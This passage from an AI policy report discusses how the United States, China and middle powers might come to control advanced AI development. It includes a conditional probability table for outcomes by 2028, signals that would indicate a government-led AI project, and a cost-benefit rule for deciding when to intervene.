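A negotiated limit is the least likely route in the near term. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit development of the most advanced AI. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a deal might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but presents the deal as a recommendation, not a prediction.

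### China and the middle powers

A Cairo Review article predicts that China will rely on "state steering". Beijing can already influence companies through registration rules, government purchases, access to computing power and direct instructions, so it has less reason to seize one. A takeover might also drive away the engineers who make the company valuable. The article therefore argues that China is further from formally nationalizing its AI companies than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to controlling them in practice.

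The conditions that might change this partly mirror the American ones:

- An indispensable company resists the state's guidance.
- A model causes a serious security or political incident.
- A crisis over Taiwan, or new sanctions, threatens the supply of chips.
- An American company crosses a dangerous threshold first.
- Chinese companies come to depend on computers abroad that Beijing cannot control.

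Even then, according to the article, tighter licensing and mandatory access would probably come before any formal seizure. China's leaders could still move faster than Washington if they changed their minds, because they would not have to persuade an independent legislature or win in court.

The United States and China may also push each other into AGI projects. An American test flight pushed the Soviet nuclear aircraft program forward, and a public American AGI project would be a much stronger signal. Chinese analysts already see the engineers at the National Security Agency as evidence that American companies serve the state, and many Americans assume the same of Chinese companies.

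Middle powers such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea have less money to spend and fewer leading companies to control. The shock that moves them to act could be losing access to American models, as foreign users of Anthropic's models briefly did in June 2026. They could respond by building shared data centers, paying for guaranteed access to American models or adopting Chinese models that anyone can download. The June episode made the Chinese models more attractive, according to the Cairo Review. A few middle powers have bargaining power, such as the Netherlands, which is home to the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Britain lost most of its access to American atomic bomb research after the Second World War, so a country that joins an American consortium would be wise to get its rights in writing.

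### A conditional forecast

The published probabilities, such as the workshop's 34% and Kalshi's 40%, are for different events. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that the US government will take control of any AI company or project before 2029 rose from 20% in November 2025 to 23% in June 2026.

The estimates below are inferences from the historical cases and the events of 2026, not published forecasts. They concern the United States through the end of 2028. A "shock" means an event that makes AI the country's leading security issue for months, such as a crippling AI-assisted attack or the proven theft of a top model. With a 30% chance of a shock, the overall probability of each outcome is

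0.3 × (probability with a shock) + 0.7 × (probability without one).

| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Without a shock | With a shock | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory review before the release of the most capable models | 40% | 80% | 52% |
| Federal spending on advanced AI above 0.1% of GDP in a year | 10% | 40% | 19% |
| Start of a government-led project | 5% | 35% | 14% |
| Agreement with China to limit development | 5% | 15% | 8% |

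The third row uses the workshop's strict definition of a government-led project. Of the ten historical cases, five involved a sudden shock, and three of those became large commitments. None of the five cases without a shock did. The estimate with a shock is 35%, lower than three in five, because companies are already developing AI and the government has milder options. The estimate without a shock is 5% rather than zero because five cases are too few to rule out such a project.

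The chance of a shock is the least certain estimate here. Doubling it to 60% would raise the probability of a government-led project to 23%. The Metaculus forecast for a Manhattan- or Apollo-style effort by early 2028 is much higher, but a program that paid companies generously without directing their training could fit that description and still not meet the strict definition.

### Signs to watch

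Speeches about a new Manhattan Project are weak evidence, because politicians make them whether or not a project is coming. Suppose such a speech is 1.2 times as likely if the government is preparing one. It would raise the probability only from 14% to about 16%. If a requirement that a company's core researchers hold security clearances were eight times as likely, it would raise the probability to about 57%. The most useful signs are ones that would be expensive or awkward to fake:

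- **Appropriations.** A request of around $30 billion a year for advanced AI would reach the threshold for a large commitment. So far the rhetoric has run ahead of the money, and The Cipher Brief notes that Washington has trimmed some of the relevant agencies while calling AI a security imperative.
- **Security clearances.** Researchers might move to guarded buildings, and foreign employees might lose access to the most advanced work.
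- **Emergency powers.** The president might use the Defense Production Act to order a company to train a new model.
- **Control over training runs.** The clearest sign would be an official with authority to start, delay or stop one.
- **Computing power.** The June memorandum calls for a plan for the security agencies' computing needs. Taking chips or electricity from commercial customers to meet them would suggest a much larger effort.
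- **Mergers.** The government might exempt rival AI companies from competition law so that they could share researchers and models.

When the Pentagon's steering committee and the Super Intelligence Force report early in 2027, a proposal with a budget, a named leader and a measurable goal would matter more than another call for study. Some signs may disappear from public view. In September 2026 the government, citing national security, ordered Kalshi to close a market in the future price of AI computing power (reported by Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026, in *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker*). A sudden rise in that price might have shown outsiders that someone was buying computing power on a very large scale.

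### Acting too early or too late

Let *p* be the chance that a government really does need to take control, *F* the cost of doing so on a false alarm, and *L* the loss from acting too late. Taking control is worth it when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *L*).

If a mistaken takeover would cost $500 billion and a late one $5 trillion, the government should act once *p* passes about 9%. A $1 billion program of preparation that would prevent only a tenth of the loss is worth paying for once *p* passes 0.2%. Because the estimated loss, *L*, is as easy to inflate as the benefit of any long shot, the formula is safest to use for steps that are cheap and reversible. These include testing models in secret, protecting them from theft, and drafting the contracts and legal orders a crisis might require.

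A false alarm could do harm even if the government later returned the companies. By then, researchers might have left, customers might have switched to foreign models, and China might have started its own project. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that major technological revolutions regularly produce calls for sweeping political control. Historical base rates give some support to its case against government control.

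The case for acting early is strongest where the damage is permanent. A government that takes over a company can later return it to its owners, but it cannot recover every copy of a stolen model. Waiting for a crisis also means improvising. The Cairo Review considers the main American risk to be that companies keep too much freedom until an emergency forces a rushed intervention on doubtful legal grounds. If a government needed eighteen months to organize a project, models' time horizons would grow about thirtyfold in that time at METR's rate of progress, so the project would have been planned around outdated models.
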